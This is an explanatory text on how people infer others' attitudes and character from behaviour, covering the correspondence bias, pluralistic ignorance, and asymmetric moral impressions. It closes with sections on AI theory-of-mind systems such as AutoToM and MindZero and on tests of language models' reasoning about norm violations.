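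Readers also take assignments into account when a writer follows them half-heartedly. Jones and Harris included a debate speech that gave arguments on both sides. Readers rated its writer at about 40 if the writer had been told to criticise Castro, and at 33 if told to defend him. Similarly, a lukewarm letter of recommendation suggests that its writer has doubts about the candidate.

The reply justifies some inference from an assigned essay, but not an arbitrarily strong one. As with black coffee in the café, a common act can only weakly confirm a hypothesis. Suppose 30% of students support Castro and 85% of all students would write in his favour if told to. The essay can then raise the probability that its writer supports him to at most 0.30 / 0.85, or about 0.35. If only two-thirds would comply, the limit is 0.45.

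The argument therefore depends on how much compliance readers expect. In 1995 Morris and Larrick repeated the Castro study and asked readers for their estimates. Readers expected 85% compliance on average, and their conclusions about the writer were consistent with their own estimates. This is the best evidence for the rational reply. The 2022 model is less convincing on this point because it combines the 88% figure for neutral writers with a wide spread of opinions. Together, these assumptions imply that about a quarter of all writers would argue for the side they had been told to oppose, which seems far too many for an exam.

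Walker and colleagues acknowledge that two errors could cancel out. Readers might wrongly think the assignment left the writer no choice, then fail to discount the essay, and so give the same ratings as readers who made neither error. Walker and colleagues also reject the easy solution of assuming that people generally underestimate the influence of situations, because that would only restate the bias in terms of probability.

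### When the strength of the situation is known

*On the Robustness and Generality of the Correspondence Bias* reports three studies in which participants showed the bias despite having full information about the situation and its effect, so uncertainty about the situation cannot explain their errors. The bias persisted even when avoiding it required only a subtraction. It also extended to inanimate objects, which suggests that people have a general difficulty correcting for circumstances rather than a special belief about human character.

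Professionals make the same mistake. Swift, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *Inflated Applicants*, found that experienced decision-makers favoured graduates of institutions with high grades and employees from forgiving business environments over equally skilled rivals. Suppose one applicant has an average grade of 3.6 from a college where the mean is 3.5, and another has 3.3 from a college where the mean is 3.0. If the two colleges admit similar students, the second applicant has done better, but someone who looks only at the grades will prefer the first.

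Gilbert and Malone list four causes of the bias: people may be unaware of the situation, expect the wrong behaviour in it, see the behaviour as more extreme than it was, or correct their first impression too little. The last cause fits the subtraction problems best. It also fits experiments in which people draw stronger conclusions about character when their attention is occupied. Walker and colleagues set those experiments aside.

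The essay studies do not refute the rational models, because the people who read the essays may have had reasonable doubts about the assignment. The results from the subtraction problems count against the claim that people use all the information they have, and a different prior cannot explain these results. They suggest that people can allow for a situation but often don't do so fully.

### Misreading one's own group

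People who infer private attitudes from behaviour that a norm requires can misjudge a whole group. In 1993 Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked students at Princeton how comfortable they were with drinking on campus, and how comfortable the average student was. On an 11-point scale, students rated their own comfort at about 5.3 and the average student's at about 7.0. The two figures cannot both be right, since the average student's comfort is the average of what students feel. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases like this, in which most members of a group privately doubt a norm but believe that most others accept it.

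One explanation is that students underestimate how much others dislike standing out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of students are comfortable with heavy drinking and join in at 95% of parties. The other 60% are uncomfortable with it but join in at 80% of parties because refusing is awkward. An observer would see students joining in 86% of the time. If she knew how often uncomfortable students join in, she could work back to the true figure of 40%. But if she thought they joined in only half the time, she would conclude that 80% of students were comfortable.

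The observer's arithmetic is correct in both cases, but in the second she has underestimated the social pressure to drink. This mistake is odd because she may have joined in for the same reason herself, but she can't see other people's reluctance, only their drinking. The error may be larger because a student drinking noisily is easier to notice and remember than one who has stayed in.

Pluralistic ignorance can also persist when observers reason correctly. If people behave the same way whatever their opinions, observers cannot use that behaviour to correct a mistaken prior about those opinions. The mistake may then help sustain the norm, because people who expect disapproval have a reason to keep complying. Prentice and Miller found that, over a term, male students' own attitudes moved towards what they wrongly took to be the norm, while female students' attitudes did not.

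In a field experiment published in 2020, Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott recruited young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. Most of the men privately supported women working outside the home, but underestimated how many similar men agreed. The researchers told a random half of them how many men in their session actually supported it. Of the men who were told, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the others. Months later, the wives of the men who were told were also more likely to have applied and interviewed for jobs outside the home.

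The men changed their behaviour when they had better evidence, which suggests that they had lacked information rather than the ability to use it. This supports the idea that they had a mistaken prior that public behaviour could not correct. The students' case also involves a mistaken likelihood, because they could observe plenty of behaviour but read too much into it.

The false consensus effect looks like the opposite error. People who would make a certain choice give higher estimates of how common it is than people who would not. Klein and colleagues had 7,205 people consider a story set in a supermarket. Those who chose one option expected 69% of others to choose it, while those who rejected it expected 43% to. Both effects can occur together. Students who are comfortable with drinking may give higher estimates of other students' comfort than uncomfortable students do, while students as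 a whole still overestimate it.

False consensus need not be a mistake. As the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued, one's own choice is evidence about what other people choose. Someone who started out thinking every percentage from 0 to 100 equally likely, and learned only their own choice, should estimate that 67% of others would make the same one. The estimates of two such people who made opposite choices would therefore differ by 33 points, more than the 26 points in the supermarket story. The effect is an error only if people give their own choice too much weight relative to everything else they know.

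### Why an immoral act can outweigh a moral one

A single theft can ruin a reputation built over years of honesty. In 1979 Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer explained this by people's assumptions about what honest and dishonest people are able or likely to do. People assume that dishonest people often behave honestly, since they may have no opportunity to steal or may be afraid of getting caught, but that honest people hardly ever steal. John Skowronski and Donal Carlston later described the difference in terms of diagnostic value, their term for how much an act reveals about character.

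Suppose, with invented numbers, that one employee in five is dishonest. Given an unlocked cash box, dishonest employees steal 20% of the time and honest ones 1% of the time. A theft raises the probability that an employee is dishonest from 20% to 83%, while leaving the money alone lowers it only to 17%.

The same reasoning gives the opposite result for ability. A strong chess player can lose a game through carelessness, but a beginner hardly ever beats a master, so we learn more about a player's ability from a win against a master than from a loss. Mende-Siedlecki, Baron and Todorov, in *Diagnostic value underlies asymmetric updating of impressions*, propose that both cases arise because people give more weight to behaviour they think is rare, including immoral acts and displays of great ability. This asymmetry supports the rational models. When only two acts are possible, the changes they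 would produce in a rational observer's belief must average to zero, weighted by each act's probability, so the rarer act must change the belief more.

The case for giving more weight to bad behaviour depends on the acts being fairly extreme. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* reports four studies of moderate traits and behaviours, with Italian and American participants. People thought that a moral person was more likely to act immorally than an immoral person was to act morally. Given those beliefs, a good act can be more diagnostic than a bad one. If, to use invented figures, fair people act unfairly 30% of the time and unfair people act fairly 15% of the time, an unfair act is 2.8 times as likely from an unfair person as from a fair one, while a fair act is 4.7 times as likely from a fair person as from an unfair one. An observer who always gave more weight to bad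 behaviour would be wrong in this case.

### Less certain beliefs about bad people

Diagnostic value and rarity concern what an act reveals. Siegel, Mathys and colleagues (2018) asked in *Beliefs about bad people are volatile* whether people also learn differently about good and bad people when the acts of both are equally informative.

Participants watched two agents repeatedly decide whether to give a stranger more electric shocks for more money. The "bad" agent would inflict an extra shock for £0.43, while the "good" agent required £2.40. Participants predicted each choice and then learned whether they were right. After every third choice, they rated how nasty or nice the agent was and how uncertain they were. The researchers matched the two sequences of choices so that an ideal Bayesian observer would learn equally well about both agents.

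In a fourth study, some participants instead predicted how many points basketball players would score. The table gives average uncertainty.

| Participants | Judgment | Bad or unskilled agent | Good or skilled agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | Morality | 28.6 | 20.6 |
| 163 | Morality | 33.1 | 24.1 |
| 109 | Morality | 29.3 | 24.2 |
| 111 | Basketball skill | 18.5 | 20.7 |

People were less certain about the bad agent each time, but no less certain about the unskilled player. Beliefs about the bad agent were also more changeable in another study, where the agents' choices were more erratic.

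The researchers described this learning with a Bayesian model. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* states the model's updating rule in words: the new belief is the old belief plus the prediction error, weighted by how uncertain the old belief was. The same surprise changes an uncertain belief more than a firm one. If an agent is 10 points kinder than expected, an observer who gives the error a weight of 0.3 raises their opinion of the agent by 3 points, while one who gives it a weight of 0.2 raises it by 2.

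One extreme act, such as a theft, can greatly lower people's opinion of someone, yet that low opinion can still be easy to revise. *How Adolescents and Adults Learn About Changes in the Trustworthiness of Others* found a similar pattern in a game where players entrusted money to partners. Players invested more when an untrustworthy partner began returning moderate amounts, but they did not invest less when a trustworthy partner fell to the same level.

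Siegel and colleagues considered whether the bad agent was simply more surprising because people expect others to behave decently. They asked other participants to predict how most people would choose. The average prediction was 0.445, on a scale where the bad agent was at 0.3 and the good agent at 0.7. This was not significantly different from the midpoint and was, if anything, closer to the bad agent. Participants who expected the agents to be nicer also did not show a larger difference in learning.

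The researchers think this happens because a threatening person raises arousal, and arousal makes beliefs less certain. In support, a fifth study with 189 participants found that beliefs about a bad agent's competence were also more changeable, although the two agents were similarly competent. The researchers suggest that the uncertainty is useful because it lets people forgive someone they have misjudged. *A Computational Phenotype of Disrupted Moral Inference in Borderline Personality Disorder* also found less certain impressions of the bad agent, but the difference was much smaller among 20 people with the disorder than among 106 without it.

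These results refute a model in which people learn in the same way from matched evidence about good and bad agents, but not Bayesian updating in general, since a Bayesian model with different levels of uncertainty describes them well. People could also have different prior beliefs about how consistent good and bad people are. Siegel and colleagues didn't test this, although they did test how well people expect others to behave. If people think that bad characters change more, they should be more willing to revise their opinions of them. The finding that people expect moderately moral individuals to act out of character more often counts against this explanation, but nobody asked the participants in the shock experiments about this.

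### Motives and limited effort

Rarity also cannot explain why people judge identical acts differently. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, describe an experiment by Mark Alicke in which a driver causes an accident while speeding home. People attributed worse mental states to him, such as recklessness, if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he wanted to hide an anniversary present. They may have wanted to blame the driver with the cocaine, or they may have reasonably guessed that someone who keeps cocaine takes more risks in general.

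Ordinary inference is a less plausible explanation for differences in blame when observers already know what the person had in mind. In one study that Kupfer and colleagues review, strong political partisans learned that a wrongdoer had acted by accident or for a good reason. This reduced their blame less if the wrongdoer belonged to the other side. The experimenters presented the excuse as fact, so partisans had less reason to doubt it than if it had come from the wrongdoer.

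The seriousness of an outcome affects both how careless people think someone was and how harshly they want to punish them. Kupfer and colleagues report that people infer more carelessness when the same act happens to cause greater harm. That can be sensible if they don't know how risky the act was, because dangerous acts are more likely to cause serious harm. But greater harm also leads people to favour harsher punishment, even after accounting for how careless they think the person was. This second effect is not an inference about the person's mind, so it neither supports nor refutes a theory of such inferences.

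Limited attention can lead people to judge others harshly, which can look like a motive to blame. People doing another task at the same time can still tell that a harm was accidental, yet they judge the person who caused it more harshly. They seem to make the correct inference but give it too little weight. Kupfer and colleagues propose that people use information about mental states when the benefits of accuracy outweigh the effort and the social risks. If so, people should consider a friend's reasons more carefully than a stranger's, because misjudging a friend has worse consequences for them.

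*If Immoral Then Unable* (2026) reports four experiments, with 1,418 participants, on an asymmetry in how people generalise between morality and ability. *Contrast bias, not confirmation bias, shapes daily impression updating* studies impressions of people and of other things, and finds that people's daily updates do not simply favour what they already believed. If the same bias affects opinions of both colleagues and cities, a wish to blame is unlikely to be its cause.

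Bets could help to show whether observers believe their harsher descriptions of the speeding driver or are only expressing disapproval. Observers could win money for correctly predicting how he will behave on his next ten journeys. If those who read about the cocaine still bet on more dangerous driving than the others do, they probably believe that he is reckless. If the two groups bet alike, the harsher descriptions probably expressed disapproval.

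## How AI systems infer goals and beliefs from behaviour

A robot that helps someone lay a table has to work out what she wants before it can fetch the right things. If she has taken two plates from a cupboard, she may be expecting one guest or about to go back for more. A program can make this inference by carrying out inverse planning explicitly, with a language model (a program trained to predict text) estimating the probabilities. Developers can also train a language model to output the hypotheses and their probabilities directly, or train a network to predict people's preferences, beliefs and goals from their routes.

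### Inverse planning with a language model

In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) used a language model only to translate sentences, such as "the player believes that there is a red key in box 1", into logical formulas. Their program then used the softmax rule to calculate each formula's probability. Its answers correlated with people's at 0.92 for beliefs and 0.93 for goals, but it went through every combination of goal and starting state in a small maze.

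Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, gave the language model much more to do. Their system answers questions about stories and videos as follows:

1. The language model picks out what the story states, such as who did what and when.
2. It selects the unknowns that the answer seems to depend on, such as what a character saw, believed or wanted.
3. It proposes a few values for each unknown, and the program discards very improbable ones.
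4. It judges how likely each link in the chain is, for example an action given a belief and a goal.
5. The program combines these judgments using Bayes' rule.
6. If the answer is still too uncertain, the program adds an unknown or goes one step further back in the story, and recalculates.

The program decides when to stop by calculating a score:

score = −(entropy of the answer) − 0.02 × (number of unknowns)

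Entropy measures uncertainty, and is 0 when one answer is certain and 0.693 when two answers are equally probable. In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. When AutoToM considers only what Kavya may have seen and believed, it gives a probability of 0.50 that she thinks the roses are fresh. The score is −0.733, which is below the required −0.693. When the program adds her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet, the probability rises to 0.97 and the score to −0.195, so it stops. The standard is undemanding, because with three unknowns the program accepts an answer to a two-way question at a probability of about two-thirds.

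Across five sets of questions, AutoToM answered 81% correctly. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model it used for its judgments, scored 63% when it answered directly. AutoToM nearly matched a version whose unknowns the researchers had chosen by hand (83%), but it called GPT-4o about 30 times per question.

### Following a search on video

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) used explicit inverse planning in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* on MMToM-QA, a benchmark with 134 videos of a simulated person searching a flat for something. Its 600 questions are about what the person wants or believes, and each has two possible answers.

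The system turns the video and an accompanying description into statements such as "the pear is in the basket". It also turns each possible answer into a hypothesis about the person's goal and belief. If the person opens a cabinet and finds no wine, the system rules out the cabinet as a place where she might believe the wine is. At each step, a language model estimates how probable her next action is under each hypothesis. The system then chooses the hypothesis that makes the whole sequence of actions more probable.

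Large language models know more about everyday life than small ones, but are harder to train for a particular task. The researchers therefore trained a small model on simulated actions and used it to correct a large one:

corrected probability ∝ large model's estimate × trained small model's estimate / untrained small model's estimate

In a made-up example, the person can open the fridge or walk to the sofa, and the large model gives the fridge a probability of 0.4. If training raised the small model's estimate for the fridge from 0.3 to 0.6, the corrected probability is 0.7.

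With a model of 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the system answered 81.3% of the questions correctly. The best earlier system had scored 76.7%, and people scored 93.0%. Without the correction, the same model scored 69.4%. The correction made the most difference on questions about the goal of someone whose belief had changed during the search, raising the score from 21%, far worse than guessing, to about 76%.

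### Training a model to state the probabilities

A helper that has to keep up with a person cannot stop to consult a language model dozens of times. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, moved most of the work into training. During training, the language model watches a series of actions and lists several possible goals, giving each a probability *q*. A planning program or another language model then estimates the likelihood of the actions under each goal. The goals also have priors, either all equal or based on a language model's judgment of how plausible they are. The model receives a reward:

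reward = Σ *q* × ln(likelihood × prior) − Σ *q* × ln *q*

Here Σ means the sum over all the goals listed, and ln is the natural logarithm. The first part rewards putting probability on goals that explain the actions well, and the second part, the entropy, rewards spreading probability across goals. Suppose that likelihood times prior is 0.08 for one goal and 0.02 for another. Bayes' rule gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which produce a reward of −2.30. Putting all the probability on the first goal gives −2.53, as does splitting it equally between the two. The reward is highest when the model's probabilities match Bayes' rule for the goals it has listed, and calculating it doesn't require knowing what the person really wanted.

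Zhang and colleagues also used the MMToM-QA questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Language model | Answering directly | Used by AutoToM | After MindZero training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 34.8 | 51.0 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.8 | 54.7 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0 | 76.5 | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 67.2 | 80.2 | – |

AutoToM improved even the much stronger models of late 2025. But GPT-5.2 reached 73.5% without AutoToM when it could reason at length before answering, so explicit inverse planning added only 3 points. With the smallest model, AutoToM did no better than a coin toss, partly because such models often fail to answer in the required format. MindZero's large lead with the smallest model therefore came more from the benefits of training it than from any weakness in explicit inverse planning. MindZero also had the advantage of training on scenes like those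 in the test.

The researchers then used the inferred goals to guide a helper in a simulated flat, where 12 students did household tasks on a computer. A helper using Qwen3-4B with MindZero training increased the students' speed by 19.7%, compared with 2.6% for the untrained model. A helper using Gemini-3-Flash increased it by 23.4%, which was not significantly different from the MindZero result.

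### Separate outputs for preference, belief and goal

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, trained a network that can predict where someone would go if her beliefs were different, for example if she thought the café was closed. A program that only predicts where she will go next cannot do this. The paper's simulated pedestrians visit 24 places of six types, such as places to eat or study. Every place is open, but a pedestrian may wrongly believe that some are closed. On each trip, she chooses a type of place, picks one of that type that she believes is open, and takes a nearly shortest route to it.

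The network estimates a pedestrian's preferences from ten of her other trips. It estimates her beliefs by combining these with five recent trips. It predicts her present goal using only those two estimates and the part of the current route it has seen. The simulation supplied the true preferences, beliefs and goals for training. No such labels exist for real people, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer cannot separate what people want from how badly they plan using behaviour alone.

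The main comparison was with a network that had the same training but could predict goals directly from the other trips, bypassing the estimates of preference and belief. Another was with explicit inverse planning that was given an accurate model of how pedestrians choose routes. The table shows how often each method's top prediction was correct when pedestrians had combinations of false beliefs that were absent from training.

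| Method | After half the route | After the whole route |
|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 34.4% | 51.9% |
| Direct prediction | 28.5% | 43.6% |
| Inverse planning | 34.0% | 94.4% |

The advantage over direct prediction is uncertain. When Doering and colleagues compared the two networks over five training runs on familiar combinations of beliefs, the network with separate estimates was correct 20% of the time, compared with 25% for direct prediction.

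The network has learned to use preferences much better than beliefs. Because it estimates the two separately, the researchers could change one and see how the predictions changed. Replacing a pedestrian's preferences with a preference for food clearly shifted the predicted destination towards places to eat. Changing beliefs had much less effect. When the researchers marked a pedestrian's actual destination as closed in her beliefs, its predicted probability fell by only 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones, although a pedestrian in the simulation never goes to a place she believes is closed. The network also predicted goals about as well when the researchers removed its belief estimate.

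### What the systems make of odd behaviour

All five systems assume that people act more or less rationally. In AutoToM, part of this assumption is in the prompt that has the language model estimate how likely an action is given a goal and a belief. The prompt describes any action that does not fit the belief as "very unlikely", except when the goal is to hinder others.

This could distort the explanation of a norm violation. In the earlier example of the reserved bay, about 7% of drivers who knew the rule parked there anyway, and there was a 69% probability that a driver who parked there didn't know it. Suppose the language model rates parking in the bay as inconsistent with believing that it is someone else's, and so estimates that only 1% of drivers who know the rule would park there. The probability that the driver doesn't know the rule then rises to 94%. The model might not lower its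 estimate in this way for a driver who wants to annoy the bay's owner, because that is a wish to hinder. AutoToM may therefore favour ignorance or spite as an explanation over a reason that outweighed the rule, such as needing to reach a pharmacy before it closed.

It won't necessarily do so every time. The same instructions require the language model to count any possible action as likely, and the model may have learned from its training text that hurried drivers ignore signs. But AutoToM chooses its unknowns from a fixed list, which has no separate entry for a norm or the social consequences of breaking it.

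MindZero learns the assumption during training, because the prompts that produce its household rewards are similar to AutoToM's. To change it, a user could rewrite AutoToM's instructions but would have to retrain MindZero. MindZero's household prior also gives very low probability to goals that defy common sense, such as putting an apple in the dishwasher. One purpose of this is to stop the model from listing every object in the flat as part of the goal, which would make almost any action look likely. But the model also learns not to suggest strange goals at all, and Bayes' rule cannot raise the probability of a goal that the model never suggests. If someone put an apple in the dishwasher to hide it from a child, the model might infer that they were washing up and give them help they didn't want. The household tests could not reveal this problem, because they included only ordinary tasks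 such as setting a table.

The video search system learned from examples that favoured successful actions over failed ones, so it may misjudge a clumsy person's goal. Behaviour that is odd whatever the person wants is less likely to mislead it. If she stops to dance, and this is equally improbable under both hypotheses about her goal, the relative probabilities of those hypotheses do not change.

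The pedestrian network treats a departure from someone's own habits as a sign of a false belief. If a pedestrian used to visit a café often but has not been there lately, the network takes this as evidence that she thinks it is closed. This is reasonable in the simulation, where preferences never change. A real customer may have stopped going because she tired of the coffee or because her doctor told her to give it up. Doering and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a link between intention and behaviour, which strongly irrational routes would break.

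### Tests of language models on norm violations

A language model might still interpret norm violations sensibly without these mechanisms, because it is trained on text in which people often discuss why others behave badly. Available tests cover only parts of this ability.

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tested for the side-effect effect in three families of open models, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. Models trained only to predict text rated good and bad side effects as similarly intentional. After fine-tuning, the further training that shapes how a model responds, the effect was significantly larger in all three families. People's average ratings were 7.62 for bad side effects and 4.47 for good ones. The result suggests that fine-tuning strengthens the effect, but it does not show why. A fine-tuned model may infer more about the chairman's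 attitude, or may be more ready to condemn him. Models without fine-tuning may also use rating scales poorly, which would hide any effect.

Other tests concern accidental breaches. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026) gave ChatGPT the Faux Pas Recognition Test, which *CogToM* (2026) also includes among its tasks for language models. In one story, Helen's husband is planning a surprise party for her, and Sarah tells Helen about a dress she was going to wear to it. To score well, a model has to notice the blunder and understand the states of mind behind it. Ten of the twenty stories contain a faux pas, which is always unintended, and the other ten contain none. A model that attributed every breach to ignorance or forgetfulness could therefore do well even if it couldn't recognise contempt.

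*Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) presents 450 norm violations and asks how the violator and observers would feel, and what observers would and should do about it. The questions cover the consequences of a violation, not its motive. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the comparison that Uttich and Lombrozo's view calls for. It gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, versions of the same stories in which someone keeps or breaks a norm, with or without praise or punishment from others.

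No one seems to have tested whether language models draw stronger conclusions about a person's mind from violations than from compliance. The lawn example could be used as a test. A model would estimate how likely a student is to be in a great hurry, then revise its estimate after learning that he crossed the lawn or went round it. Crossing should change the estimate more if there is a keep-off sign and most students obey it, while going round should change it more if there is no sign and most students cross. A model that had learned only to treat walking on lawns as suspicious would get the case without a sign wrong.
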